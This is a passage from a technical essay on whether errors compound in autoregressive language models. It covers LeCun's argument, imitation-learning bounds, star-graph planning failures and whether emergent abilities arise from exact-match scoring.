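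If e counts visible mistakes, it is fairly easy to measure, but the formula then needs another term for repairs. Counting only fatal mistakes removes the need for that term but makes e difficult to measure, because one has to know what the model would have gone on to write.

### An error rate that falls along the output

Even with no recovery, the probability of success doesn't have to approach zero as the output gets longer. The product of the factors (1 − hₜ) approaches a positive limit if the hazard rates hₜ add up to a finite number and none of them is 1. All three models in the table have a 1% chance of failing at the first step.

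| Hazard rate at step t | Success over 100 steps | Over 10,000 steps | As length grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.6% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/t | 94.9% | 90.7% | 0 |
| 0.01/t² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

A success rate that goes to zero in the limit can still be high after many steps. In the middle row, it is 87% after a million steps. Similarly, with a constant error rate of one in a million, the success rate goes to zero as the answer gets longer, but it stays above 50% for nearly 700,000 steps.

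Majumdar proves the converse result. If the chance of a fatal token never drops below some floor ε while the output is still acceptable, then an output of L tokens is acceptable with probability at most e^(−εL), where e here is the base of natural logarithms. The proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. The floor depends on how correctness is measured. Exact matching makes any departure from the reference text fatal, but a measure based on meaning allows synonyms and paraphrases, so the floor can be much lower or may not exist.

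So LeCun's conclusion allows the error rate to vary but requires it to stay above some positive floor. Some outputs might not meet that requirement. In a proof, for example, the early choice of method may settle most of what follows, so that the last lines are nearly automatic. In other tasks, there is no reason for the steps to get easier. Adding the 900th number to a running total is the same job as adding the first, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on that task got worse as it went on.

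### Tokens, lines and tool calls

LeCun counts errors per token. If each token had a 1% chance of being a fatal error, half of all 69-token answers, which are about fifty words long, would be wrong. Any current chatbot does far better than that on ordinary questions, so either its error rate per token is much lower or most of its tokens carry almost no risk.

The calculation works with any unit as long as the accuracy and the length use the same one. If an agent makes 50 tool calls of 400 tokens each and succeeds half the time, then with constant, independent errors it gets 98.6% of its tool calls right and 99.9965% of its tokens. It would be a mistake to take a benchmark's accuracy per question and raise it to the number of tokens in an answer. In Miranda's post, the length can mean proof steps, code tokens, words or tactics (commands in a proof assistant), so an error rate fitted to one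 of these doesn't directly apply to another.

Larger units leave out errors that the model corrects along the way. If a model makes a mistake in its reasoning, notices it, and then makes the right tool call, the call counts as one correct step, whereas a count of tokens would include the mistake. The assumption that a model never recovers from errors is therefore more believable for tool calls than for tokens. But a long unit may contain anything from a file listing to a difficult design decision, and a single accuracy for both is not very informative. The most useful unit is usually the smallest one that a person or program can judge right or wrong on its own, such as a line of a formal proof.

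### Key tokens

In the earlier example of a 1,000-token answer, only ten tokens were decisive. A revision of LeCun's formula from 2025 builds this in. It supposes that an output has k key tokens with error rate e_key, and that the other n − k tokens have a much lower rate, e_non:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Suppose 100 tokens out of 1,000 are key, each key token has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors in the rest never cause failure. The probability of success is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Applying the 1% error rate to all 1,000 tokens would give 0.004%. Supporters of the revision conclude that reliability depends on a few decisions rather than on length, and that this explains why models stay coherent over thousands of tokens.

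The conclusion follows only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the output. If they remain a tenth of it, an output of 10,000 tokens has 1,000 of them, and success drops to 0.004%. The decay is still exponential, but ten times slower. LeCun's original formula gives nearly the same answers if e is the average error rate over all tokens. That average is 0.1% here, and 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is also 37%. The revision corrects the mistake of applying an error rate from difficult tokens to easy ones.

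Supporters estimate the share of key tokens at 5 to 10% by combining results from other people's research, most of which addressed different questions. Fang and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of tokens depend strongly on distant text, but a minus sign can be decisive while depending only on the line above it. Research on adversarial attacks shows that changing a few well-chosen words can flip a model's answer, but those words are in the input, not the output. Other studies found that models direct most of their attention (the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens) to a small part of the context. This helps engineers decide what to leave out of memory, but it doesn't show where errors occur.

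Majority voting, in which a model answers a mathematics problem several times and a program takes the most common answer, often raises accuracy a good deal. We should expect this even if LeCun's assumptions are exactly right, although supporters also cite it as proof that errors don't compound. Suppose errors compound until only 37% of attempts succeed. The successful attempts all end in the same number, while the failures go wrong in different places and mostly end in different numbers, so the right answer usually wins the vote.

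A small share of tokens quite plausibly accounts for most of the risk. The figure of 5 to 10% is a guess, and the share must differ between an essay and arithmetic. One could test this directly by replacing single tokens in a model's outputs, letting the model continue from each replacement, and counting how often the result changes.

### Objections and replies

The writer Gwern makes the bluntest objection in the discussion under *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, offering a three-word proof that LeCun is wrong: "inner monologue works". Inner monologue means letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers. A model can reach a wrong answer this way, notice the problem and revise it, so the probability of error rises and then falls, which would be impossible if errors could only accumulate.

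This shows that visible mistakes are not always permanent. It doesn't show how often models make such repairs, and occasional repairs would not much change the forecast for a very long task. The commenter who derived that long sampled texts are improbable as human text accepts the point about factual errors, but still expects the model to face more and more unfamiliar input as it writes, a claim that doesn't depend on the formula.

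The same commenter tried chess as an example in 2023, with models that are now long out of date. GPT-4 played legal moves for much longer than GPT-3.5 had, but 25 moves into a game against a chess program it lost track of the board and gave three illegal moves. The result fits both readings of the formula, because the horizon had grown a lot but was still finite.

LeCun may not disagree with Gwern as much as it appears. According to an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he said in May 2023 that the weakness lay in autoregressive generation by itself, and that adding a planner or a chain of thought could solve it. If the notes are accurate, he was criticizing models that write their answers straight through, and his argument would largely not apply to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought first. However, his Harvard slides from March 2024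 still include the line about a major redesign, and it is unclear whether a chain of thought qualifies as one.

In the podcast interview, Lex Fridman also asked LeCun whether the truth, which is presumably well represented in the training data, should pull the model back towards it. LeCun said no, because developers can fine-tune a model on the questions people usually ask, and perhaps cover 80% of them, but the set of possible prompts is so large that training can cover only a tiny part of it. Outside that part, he said, the model will produce nonsense.

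LeCun's reply raises a reasonable worry about which prompts a model handles badly, but it doesn't address Fridman's question, which was whether a model that has begun to go wrong tends to recover. A model could fail on strange prompts from the first token and still be very stable over long answers to familiar ones. Its failures would then be concentrated in certain prompts, and (1 − e)ⁿ with one average value of e would describe them poorly.

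The formula also applies outside token prediction, to any process in which n things must go right without any checking, such as a person copying out figures. LeCun's proposed alternative is a system that uses a model of the world to predict the results of a sequence of actions, and searches for a sequence that meets its objectives before acting. The ability to compare and discard plans would protect such a system from compounding errors. Language models can also do some of this by writing several drafts or running tests on their code.

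LeCun's main objection to language models now seems to be that the real world is hard to predict, an argument that doesn't depend on the 2023 formula. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he had left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, and that he regards language models as a dead end. His 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things such models were bad at. By October 2026, according to a Chinese report of remarks he made in Seoul (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026), he was saying that they excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. Proofs and programs can be long, and one wrong step can ruin them, so success there is hard to reconcile with treating the 2023 formula as a practical limit on length.

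### Turning the argument into a test

In a May 2026 post, Miranda treats the argument as a statistical model that could fit badly. Miranda proposes pairing a trained language model with a verifier, such as the checker in the proof assistant Lean, measuring how the success rate changes with output length, and comparing how well three statistical models fit the results. In LeCun's model, the probability of success falls by the same factor with every step. In the second, the system can go off track but has some chance of returning at each step. In the third, a baseline, length makes no difference.

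On a logarithmic scale, LeCun's model predicts a straight downward line, the baseline predicts a flat line, and the model with recovery predicts a line that falls and then levels off. Miranda argues that if the model with recovery fits best, the formula is algebraically correct but wrongly describes the systems people use. The important comparison would then be between language models with and without a verifier, and there would be less reason to abandon autoregressive models for the energy-based models LeCun prefers, which score whole outputs instead of predicting them piece by piece.

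The post describes the test but reports no results. The results could also be harder to interpret than Miranda suggests, because the success rate can level off without the model correcting any mistakes. If half the problems are easy for the model and half are beyond it, success on the hard ones soon falls to near zero as length grows, while success on the easy ones barely changes, so the combined rate flattens near 50%. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting the steps in each run that the verifier rejected and the model then got right.

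## What loss guarantees when a model continues its own text

With teacher forcing, a model's loss reflects only correct histories. In use, the history includes the model's own text, and one early mistake can lead to a context unlike anything the model trained on. This mismatch is known as exposure bias. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes the danger that a model trained only on correct histories has not learned to recover from bad ones. If such a model writes a false line in a proof, its loss on flawless proofs doesn't measure how well it can continue from there.

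The oldest estimates of the damage from compounding errors come from imitation learning, in which a program (the learner) copies an expert's recorded actions. Training a language model on human text is an example, with the writers as the expert, each token as an action, and the text so far as the state.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of compounding errors can grow quadratically with the length of the task. Suppose that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and that the learner picks a different action with probability ε at each step in the states the expert reaches. With the expert in control, the learner would be wrong εT times on average over T steps. With the learner in control, its first mistake may lead to a state the expert never reached, and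 in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong too. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 mistakes in total. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, so

expected mistakes ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

With T = 100 steps and ε = 0.1%, this is about 5 mistakes instead of 0.1. If ε is only an average over the steps, all the risk could fall on the first step, which raises the worst case to εT², or 10 mistakes.

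Copying a row of identical bits comes close to this. Suppose that a model writes each bit by copying the one before, and flips it by accident with probability ε. One accident makes all the later bits wrong until a second accident flips them back. The expected number of wrong bits is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote this formula from an earlier example by Kääriäinen. With an ε of 0.1%, it gives 4.7 wrong bits out of 100 and 284 out of 1,000. If the model had the correct history at each position, it would average 0.1 wrong bits out of 100 and 1 out of 1,000.

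The quadratic bound applies only to the number of mistakes. Even with exposure bias, the chance of making any mistake is at most εT, here 10% over 100 steps, because the learner stays in the expert's states until its first mistake. The quadratic bound matters when later steps count separately, or when someone has to repair the output.

### Training on the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's runs. Then it acts by itself, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The developer adds these labels to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to the length of the task, the extra cost is at most about

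u × T × ε

Here u is the most error that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within three steps, u is about 3, and the total error grows in proportion to T instead of T². If even the expert can't recover from some mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

The two bounds also measure ε in different states. The quadratic bound uses the error rate in the expert's states, while DAgger's uses the error rate in states that learners reached during training, where the right action may be harder to learn. If learners often reach such hard states, DAgger's advantage is smaller than it would be if ε were the same in both bounds.

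A direct equivalent for language models would be a teacher who corrects the model's own drafts token by token. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but it usually rewards the result instead of correcting each step.

### The guarantee from total excess loss

For most text, ε has no clear meaning, because several tokens may be acceptable at one position. Excess loss still works. By the chain rule, the excess losses at successive tokens add up to the divergence between the model's distribution over whole texts and that of the text's source. Pinsker's inequality then limits how far the probability of any event can differ between them. Taking success as the event gives

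difference in success rate ≤ √(total excess loss / 2)

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the model's excess loss is 0.0002 nats per token. The total is 0.02 nats, and the square root of half that is 0.1, so the model's success rate can be at most 10 percentage points below that of the people who wrote such answers. If they were right 95% of the time, the model is right at least 85% of the time. For 1,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each, the total is 10 nats and the limit is 224 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because success rates can never differ by more than 100 points.

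If the source always succeeds, a related inequality gives the stronger result that the model succeeds with probability at least e^(−total excess loss). The table shows both results.

| Tokens | Excess loss per token (nats) | Total excess (nats) | Largest possible difference in success (Pinsker) | Lowest possible success if the source never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 10 points | 98% |
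| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 32 points | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 6.93 | no guarantee | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | no guarantee | 0.005% |

The third row shows the weaker model from the earlier example with ten decisive tokens. Its actual success rate of 0.1% is the lowest the inequality allows. Total excess loss alone can't give a better guarantee, because all the excess could fall on decisive tokens.

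A loss measured on human text can limit failures on text the model writes itself, for the same reason that the εT bound holds. A model with a small total excess loss rarely writes anything the source would not have written, so it rarely reaches an unfamiliar context. The bound already counts every such case as a failure, which is the worst possible outcome. The calculation assumes nothing about whether errors are independent or whether the model recovers from them.

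The guarantee also requires that the program sample at a temperature of 1 from the model whose loss was measured, and that the prompts and answers used to measure the loss be of the same kind as those in use. It is relative to the source of the text, so a model that perfectly imitates careless writers makes errors as often as they do.

At Chinchilla's estimated average excess of 0.157 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee beyond 12 tokens. Keeping the difference within 10 percentage points over 1,000 tokens would require an excess of at most 0.00002 nats per token, nearly 8,000 times smaller. Models can still write good 1,000-token answers without this guarantee, probably because most of their excess loss comes from harmless choices of wording.

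### When length need not matter

The bounds above take an error rate or an excess loss as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead asked how well a model does after training on a given number of examples. They found that training with logarithmic loss, the loss used for language models, can avoid any extra dependence on length.

Their measure of the gap between the model's distribution over whole outputs, q, and the expert's, p, is the squared Hellinger distance:

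H² = Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²

Unlike excess loss, it can never exceed 2. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they prove that the model's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4R × H², where R is the largest total reward for a task. Training on n examples makes H² small. If developers choose from M candidate models, then with probability 1 − δ the shortfall is at most

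8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

The number of steps doesn't appear. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 99% confidence, the shortfall is at most one percentage point, whether the answers have 100 tokens or 10,000. (These are toy numbers. A real network has far too many possible settings to count this way, although the theory extends to some infinite families of models.)

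The proof relies on the learner and the expert having identical histories until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so an analysis of whole runs doesn't need to consider how the learner behaves in unfamiliar states.

The result requires one of the candidate models to match the expert exactly. The candidates must also use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, because separate parameters for each step would mean more to learn in longer tasks. The total reward must have a fixed limit R, such as one point for a right answer. If each step earns its own point, R equals the number of steps and the shortfall grows in proportion to length, though not to its square. When the expert's choices vary, as writers' do, the shortfall generally shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so reducing it takes many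 more examples.

Under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training, as DAgger does, can do better across all families of models. Foster and colleagues still expect such methods to help in practice, for example when the expert's early behavior is hard to imitate but correcting a deviation later is easy.

They tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, with runs of 50 to 500 steps. As runs got longer, the gap between learner and expert hardly changed for the walking figure and shrank in the game. But the gap grew with length in the one experiment that involved generating text, where a small transformer learned to close brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex model, and the expert's weights did grow in a way that fits this explanation.

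The condition that some candidate matches the expert exactly is also doubtful for language models, which have limited capacity and learn from the writing of millions of people. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when this condition fails, next-token training may pick a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the source is larger than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to length, even if the best candidate is very close to the source. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001, training on sequences of 1,000 tokens could produce a model with a squared distance of around 0.1.

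Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every training objective that adds up a loss over tokens has this weakness in the worst case. A different statistical method avoids it, but takes an impractical amount of computation. They also prove that, for a simplified family of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth with length. These worst-case results don't show how much accuracy a real language model loses this way.

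### Coverage and repeated attempts

Total excess loss can grow with length even when a model is good enough to be useful. Chen and colleagues therefore use the coverage count introduced earlier, the share of the source's responses that are at least N times less probable under the model than under the source. If this share is 5%, sampling on the order of N answers from the model and keeping the best one should do at most roughly 5 percentage points worse than the source. This requires some way to recognize the best answer, such as a test suite.

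Excess loss limits the coverage count, but only weakly:

share of poorly covered responses ≤ total excess loss / (ln N − 1)

Bringing this limit down to 10% takes about 10^44 attempts when the total excess is 10 nats. In the graph-reasoning experiments, the total excess after training grew in proportion to length, but the coverage count did not, and repeated sampling still worked.

The difference arises partly because rare cases can dominate excess loss. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is "yes" and the rest are "no", and that a training set of 1,000 answers contains no "yes". The model that fits this set best gives "yes" a probability of zero. Its excess loss is infinite because its loss on a "yes" is the negative logarithm of zero, even though it covers all but one answer in 10,000.

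Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Coverage can improve with more training data without an explicit penalty for length, and it improves faster for larger N. In one family of models, coverage depends roughly on how many tokens are hard to predict from earlier ones, rather than on length. The main theorem again assumes that some candidate model matches the source, and it applies to the model that fits the training data best. Ordinary gradient descent may not find that model, and in their analysis it can make coverage depend on length again. Rescaling each update removes that dependence in theory.

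Coverage also matters for further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that the model itself produces and so can't easily reinforce a right answer that almost never comes up. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers understand this connection less well than the one between coverage and repeated sampling. Still, it suggests comparing base models for such training by drawing the same number of answers from each and counting the problems for which at least one answer is right.

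### When the predictor itself is wrong

An accurate next-token predictor can fail because its few errors compound. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that training may also fail to produce an accurate predictor. They demonstrate this with a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead outward from a center. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's connections, along with the center and the end of one path, and has to write out that path from the center. For example, with connections 7→3, 3→9, 7→5 and 5→2, center 7 and goal 2, the answer is 7, 5, 2.

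The only difficult choice is the first node after the center. The model could find it easily by working backwards from the end of the path, because exactly one connection leads to each node. But during training, the model always receives the correct previous node, so given 5, it can find 2 just by looking up the connection that starts with 5. Once it has learned this shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to trace paths. It has to learn the whole backward search from the first choice alone, where a partly correct search does no better than guessing.

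Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large, an older pretrained transformer. The node counts include the center.

| Graph | Guessing | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | No correct history in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
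| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than guessing. A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed in the same way. Writing the path backwards made the task easy, so the models were capable of the necessary search. The last column shows results from training with meaningless symbols in place of the correct history, which made the shortcut impossible. This worked for GPT-2 Large on three of the five graphs, but the models trained from scratch almost always failed to learn this way.

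Errors hardly accumulated. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, the small transformer's accuracy barely fell, even on paths of 40 nodes. When they supplied a random first node, both transformers followed the path from that node to its end at least 99.7% of the time, except on the graph with 20 paths.

A model can have a low average loss per token and still fail often. Suppose a graph has two paths of 20 nodes, and a model splits its probability evenly between the two possible first nodes but predicts every later node perfectly. Its loss is 0.69 nats on the first token and zero on the other 19, an average of 0.035, yet it takes the wrong path half the time. The total loss is more informative, because e^(−0.69), or 50%, is the probability that the model generates the whole correct path.

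Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that checking and backtracking can't fix a model that never learned to plan. That seems too strong for these small graphs, because a checker could reject a path that ends in the wrong place, and a model that guesses evenly among five paths would need about five attempts. The argument is more convincing for larger tasks, where ten such choices in a row would give nearly ten million combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories with planned twists pose the same difficulty, but they did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

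### Later work on the path-finding task

The failure still occurs under the original conditions, but it is easier to avoid than it first appeared. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the chance-level results, as did Frydenlund's *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), even on graphs of nine nodes and with new graphs throughout training. Small changes to the training made the task learnable for the same kind of model. One change was to hide or replace some of the correct nodes in the training input, so that the model had to learn to follow several connections at once. Another was to train it to rank all the upcoming nodes in order.

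Frydenlund concludes that the shortcut is not the only cause, and that the task is hard because it has no easier subtasks to learn from. On this view, the task is too minimal to provide much evidence about richer planning problems, which usually contain easier parts. However, the modified methods also had more trouble as graphs grew, and the experiments used at most 5 paths and 15 nodes per path.

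Other researchers have changed what the model predicts. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that predicting several future tokens at once works on star graphs, the number puzzle Countdown and logic problems. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on star graphs with five paths of length five, while training a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy. The training data may explain some of these differences. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that some earlier successes used new graphs in every batch, which is easier than using the original fixed set of 200,000. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds future subgoals to the training text without changing the model.

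The original experiments also suggest a test for other tasks that a model often fails, which is to give it the correct first decision and let it continue. If it then nearly always succeeds, as on the star graphs, it fails because it gets that decision wrong, not because errors accumulate over later steps.

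## Scoring exact answers

Many tests score by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every part of it is right. This can make steady improvement look sudden. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts an example from Ganguli and colleagues, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

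Researchers call such jumps emergent abilities. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defines them as abilities that large models have and small models lack, and adds that they are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a small fall in loss could bring an unexpected ability. Researchers might be able to predict the jumps by using a different score, though, if the scoring rule produces them.

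### From loss to exact match

Schaeffer and colleagues argue for the second explanation. Suppose that the loss on a task's answers falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative. The formula has no irreducible loss, which is reasonable for arithmetic because only one digit is right at each position. That is also why, as explained earlier, e^(−loss) is a fair estimate of token accuracy here:

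token accuracy p = e^(−loss)

If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent and use the formula as an approximation. They compare exact match with token edit distance, the fewest tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the output into the right answer. If the output has the right length, the expected distance is about L × (1 − p), the expected number of wrong tokens.

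| Token accuracy | Loss (nats) | Five-token answers exactly right | Expected wrong tokens in five | Twenty-token answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 | 0.0001% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 | 82% |

When token accuracy is 0.5, one more percentage point adds about 0.3 points to exact match on five-token answers. At 0.95, it adds about 4 points. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by 0.05 in both cases.

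Length and loss appear in the formula only as a product, so on the usual graph, with model size on a logarithmic scale, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. Improvement on long answers looks more sudden mainly because the scores start lower. A model that picks digits at random gets 10% of one-digit answers right but 0.001% of five-digit answers, so its five-digit score can improve many times over and still look like zero.

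The addition results above fit this explanation fairly well. If each sum had four independent digits, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to digit accuracies of 32%, 53% and 95%. Doubling the model's size gave the first gain, of 21 points, and making it 13 times larger gave the second, of 42 points. Digit accuracy therefore rose no faster per doubling in the second step than in the first, and part of the apparent jump comes from having no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

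### Rescoring GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual.

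They then generated more test questions, because a test of 100 questions can't show a success rate between 0 and 1%. A model that is right 0.1% of the time scores zero on 90% of such tests. With larger test sets, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

Berti and colleagues object that the second result is plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look mild. That axis suits a test of the formula because it shows whether small models score zero or just close to it, but the rise matters just as much to someone who needs right answers. Berti and colleagues also find the edit-distance curves less regular than the paper suggests. With only four models per curve, neither side can say much about smoothness.

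### Other benchmarks and deliberate jumps

The next test used BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The second gives credit only when the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

This is suggestive, but if most tasks used the same score, most of the jumps would appear under that score even if it did nothing to cause them. Some jumps will also occur by chance, because about 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 model families give 88,000 curves.

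Schaeffer and colleagues also searched for jumps automatically, by dividing the range of a model family's scores by a typical change from one size to the next. They used a cutoff of 100, which Berti and colleagues consider too strict. Four models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5 on this measure, although most people would probably call the last step a jump. The 92% figure comes from the hand-made list and does not depend on the cutoff.

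Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in the scores of models that process images. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a fixed limit, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten digits showed the same effect when a group of images counted as correct only if every image in it was classified correctly.

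So a scoring rule can create a jump in scores when the underlying improvement is smooth. Scoring rules may not explain every jump reported in the literature, though, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### When one mistake makes many digits wrong

Token edit distance is also flawed, because it can treat a large numerical error as a small one. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. The answer 2724 is off by 7,000, but correcting it takes only one edit if each digit is a token.

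The opposite can also happen, as Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found with much longer sums in *AI-rithmetic*. They asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer, with 100 sums for each length. Accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Two kinds of mistake explained most of the wrong answers.

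In one kind of error, a model would carry a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or fail to carry from a column that added up to 10. About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 such columns. For several models, the errors roughly fitted an independent chance of failure p at each of these columns, which gives a success rate of (1 − p)ⁿ, where n counts only those columns. If p were 2%, for example, a model would get 74% of 75-digit sums right. Applying the 2% to all 75 columns would give 22%.

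In the other kind of mistake, the model shifted one number left or right before adding, a single error that can make most of the answer wrong. Edit distances therefore fell into two groups, with small ones mostly from carrying errors and large ones mostly from shifts. A distance of 40 may mean 40 mistakes or one, so the formula L × (1 − p) no longer describes what went wrong.

Accuracy did not fall steadily with length. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits and leaves a shorter group at the end when the digits don't divide evenly.

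### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some abilities appear suddenly even when answers aren't scored by exact match. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared scores with pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, and tested each at many points during training. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size.

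On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese translation. Scores on these four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

An answer on MMLU or C-Eval is a single letter, so errors that multiply over a long answer can't explain the delay. Du and colleagues also replaced accuracy with two continuous scores on these benchmarks, including the probability of the right option, and neither rose above chance before the threshold. They did not do this for the mathematics problems. Those solutions take several steps, so the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues could still explain much of the rise there.

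The threshold of 2.2 applies only to models with the same tokenizer and training text, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 does not show that it passed the same threshold.

*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) examines 56 models using a continuous score. Performance improved smoothly on a set of Persian questions but still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic questions. Before the sharp rise, average performance was flat because opposite trends on easy and hard questions roughly cancelled out.

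Luck in training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size on addition, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They trained the models on sums of length up to 35 and tested them on sums of length 40. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one mostly successful and the other mostly unsuccessful. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

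To check whether exact-match scoring caused the two groups, Zhao and colleagues recorded the highest token loss in each answer. This is a sensible continuous substitute because if the highest loss is below 0.69 nats, every correct token has a probability above 0.5, and greedy decoding gets the whole answer right. The two groups remained under this measure. Since developers usually train only one large model of each size, the same underlying trend could look smooth in one model family and sudden in another.

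Even the probability of a single token can jump during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia model, up to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in its context. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

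At the same moment, parts of the network learned which earlier tokens to draw information from. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into the previous checkpoint, that checkpoint showed most of the gain. The models were small and the tasks simple, so larger models may learn complex skills differently. But the result contradicts the assumption that token accuracy always improves smoothly. Average loss can still fall smoothly if many small jumps occur at different times.

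Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang of more than 5,000 models, which found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. The study is limited as evidence against sharp transitions because combining models with different training can blur transitions that happen at different model sizes.

Current evidence suggests that exact-match scoring explains some sudden rises in scores but not others. For a task with one right answer, researchers can check whether it explains a particular rise by plotting the probability of each correct token across a series of models. If those probabilities improve steadily while the exact-match score jumps, the scoring rule probably caused the jump.

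### What the user needs

Even when a smoother score removes a sudden rise in measured performance, the user may still need the exact answer. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many reasoning tasks are similar, because one wrong step can ruin the result.

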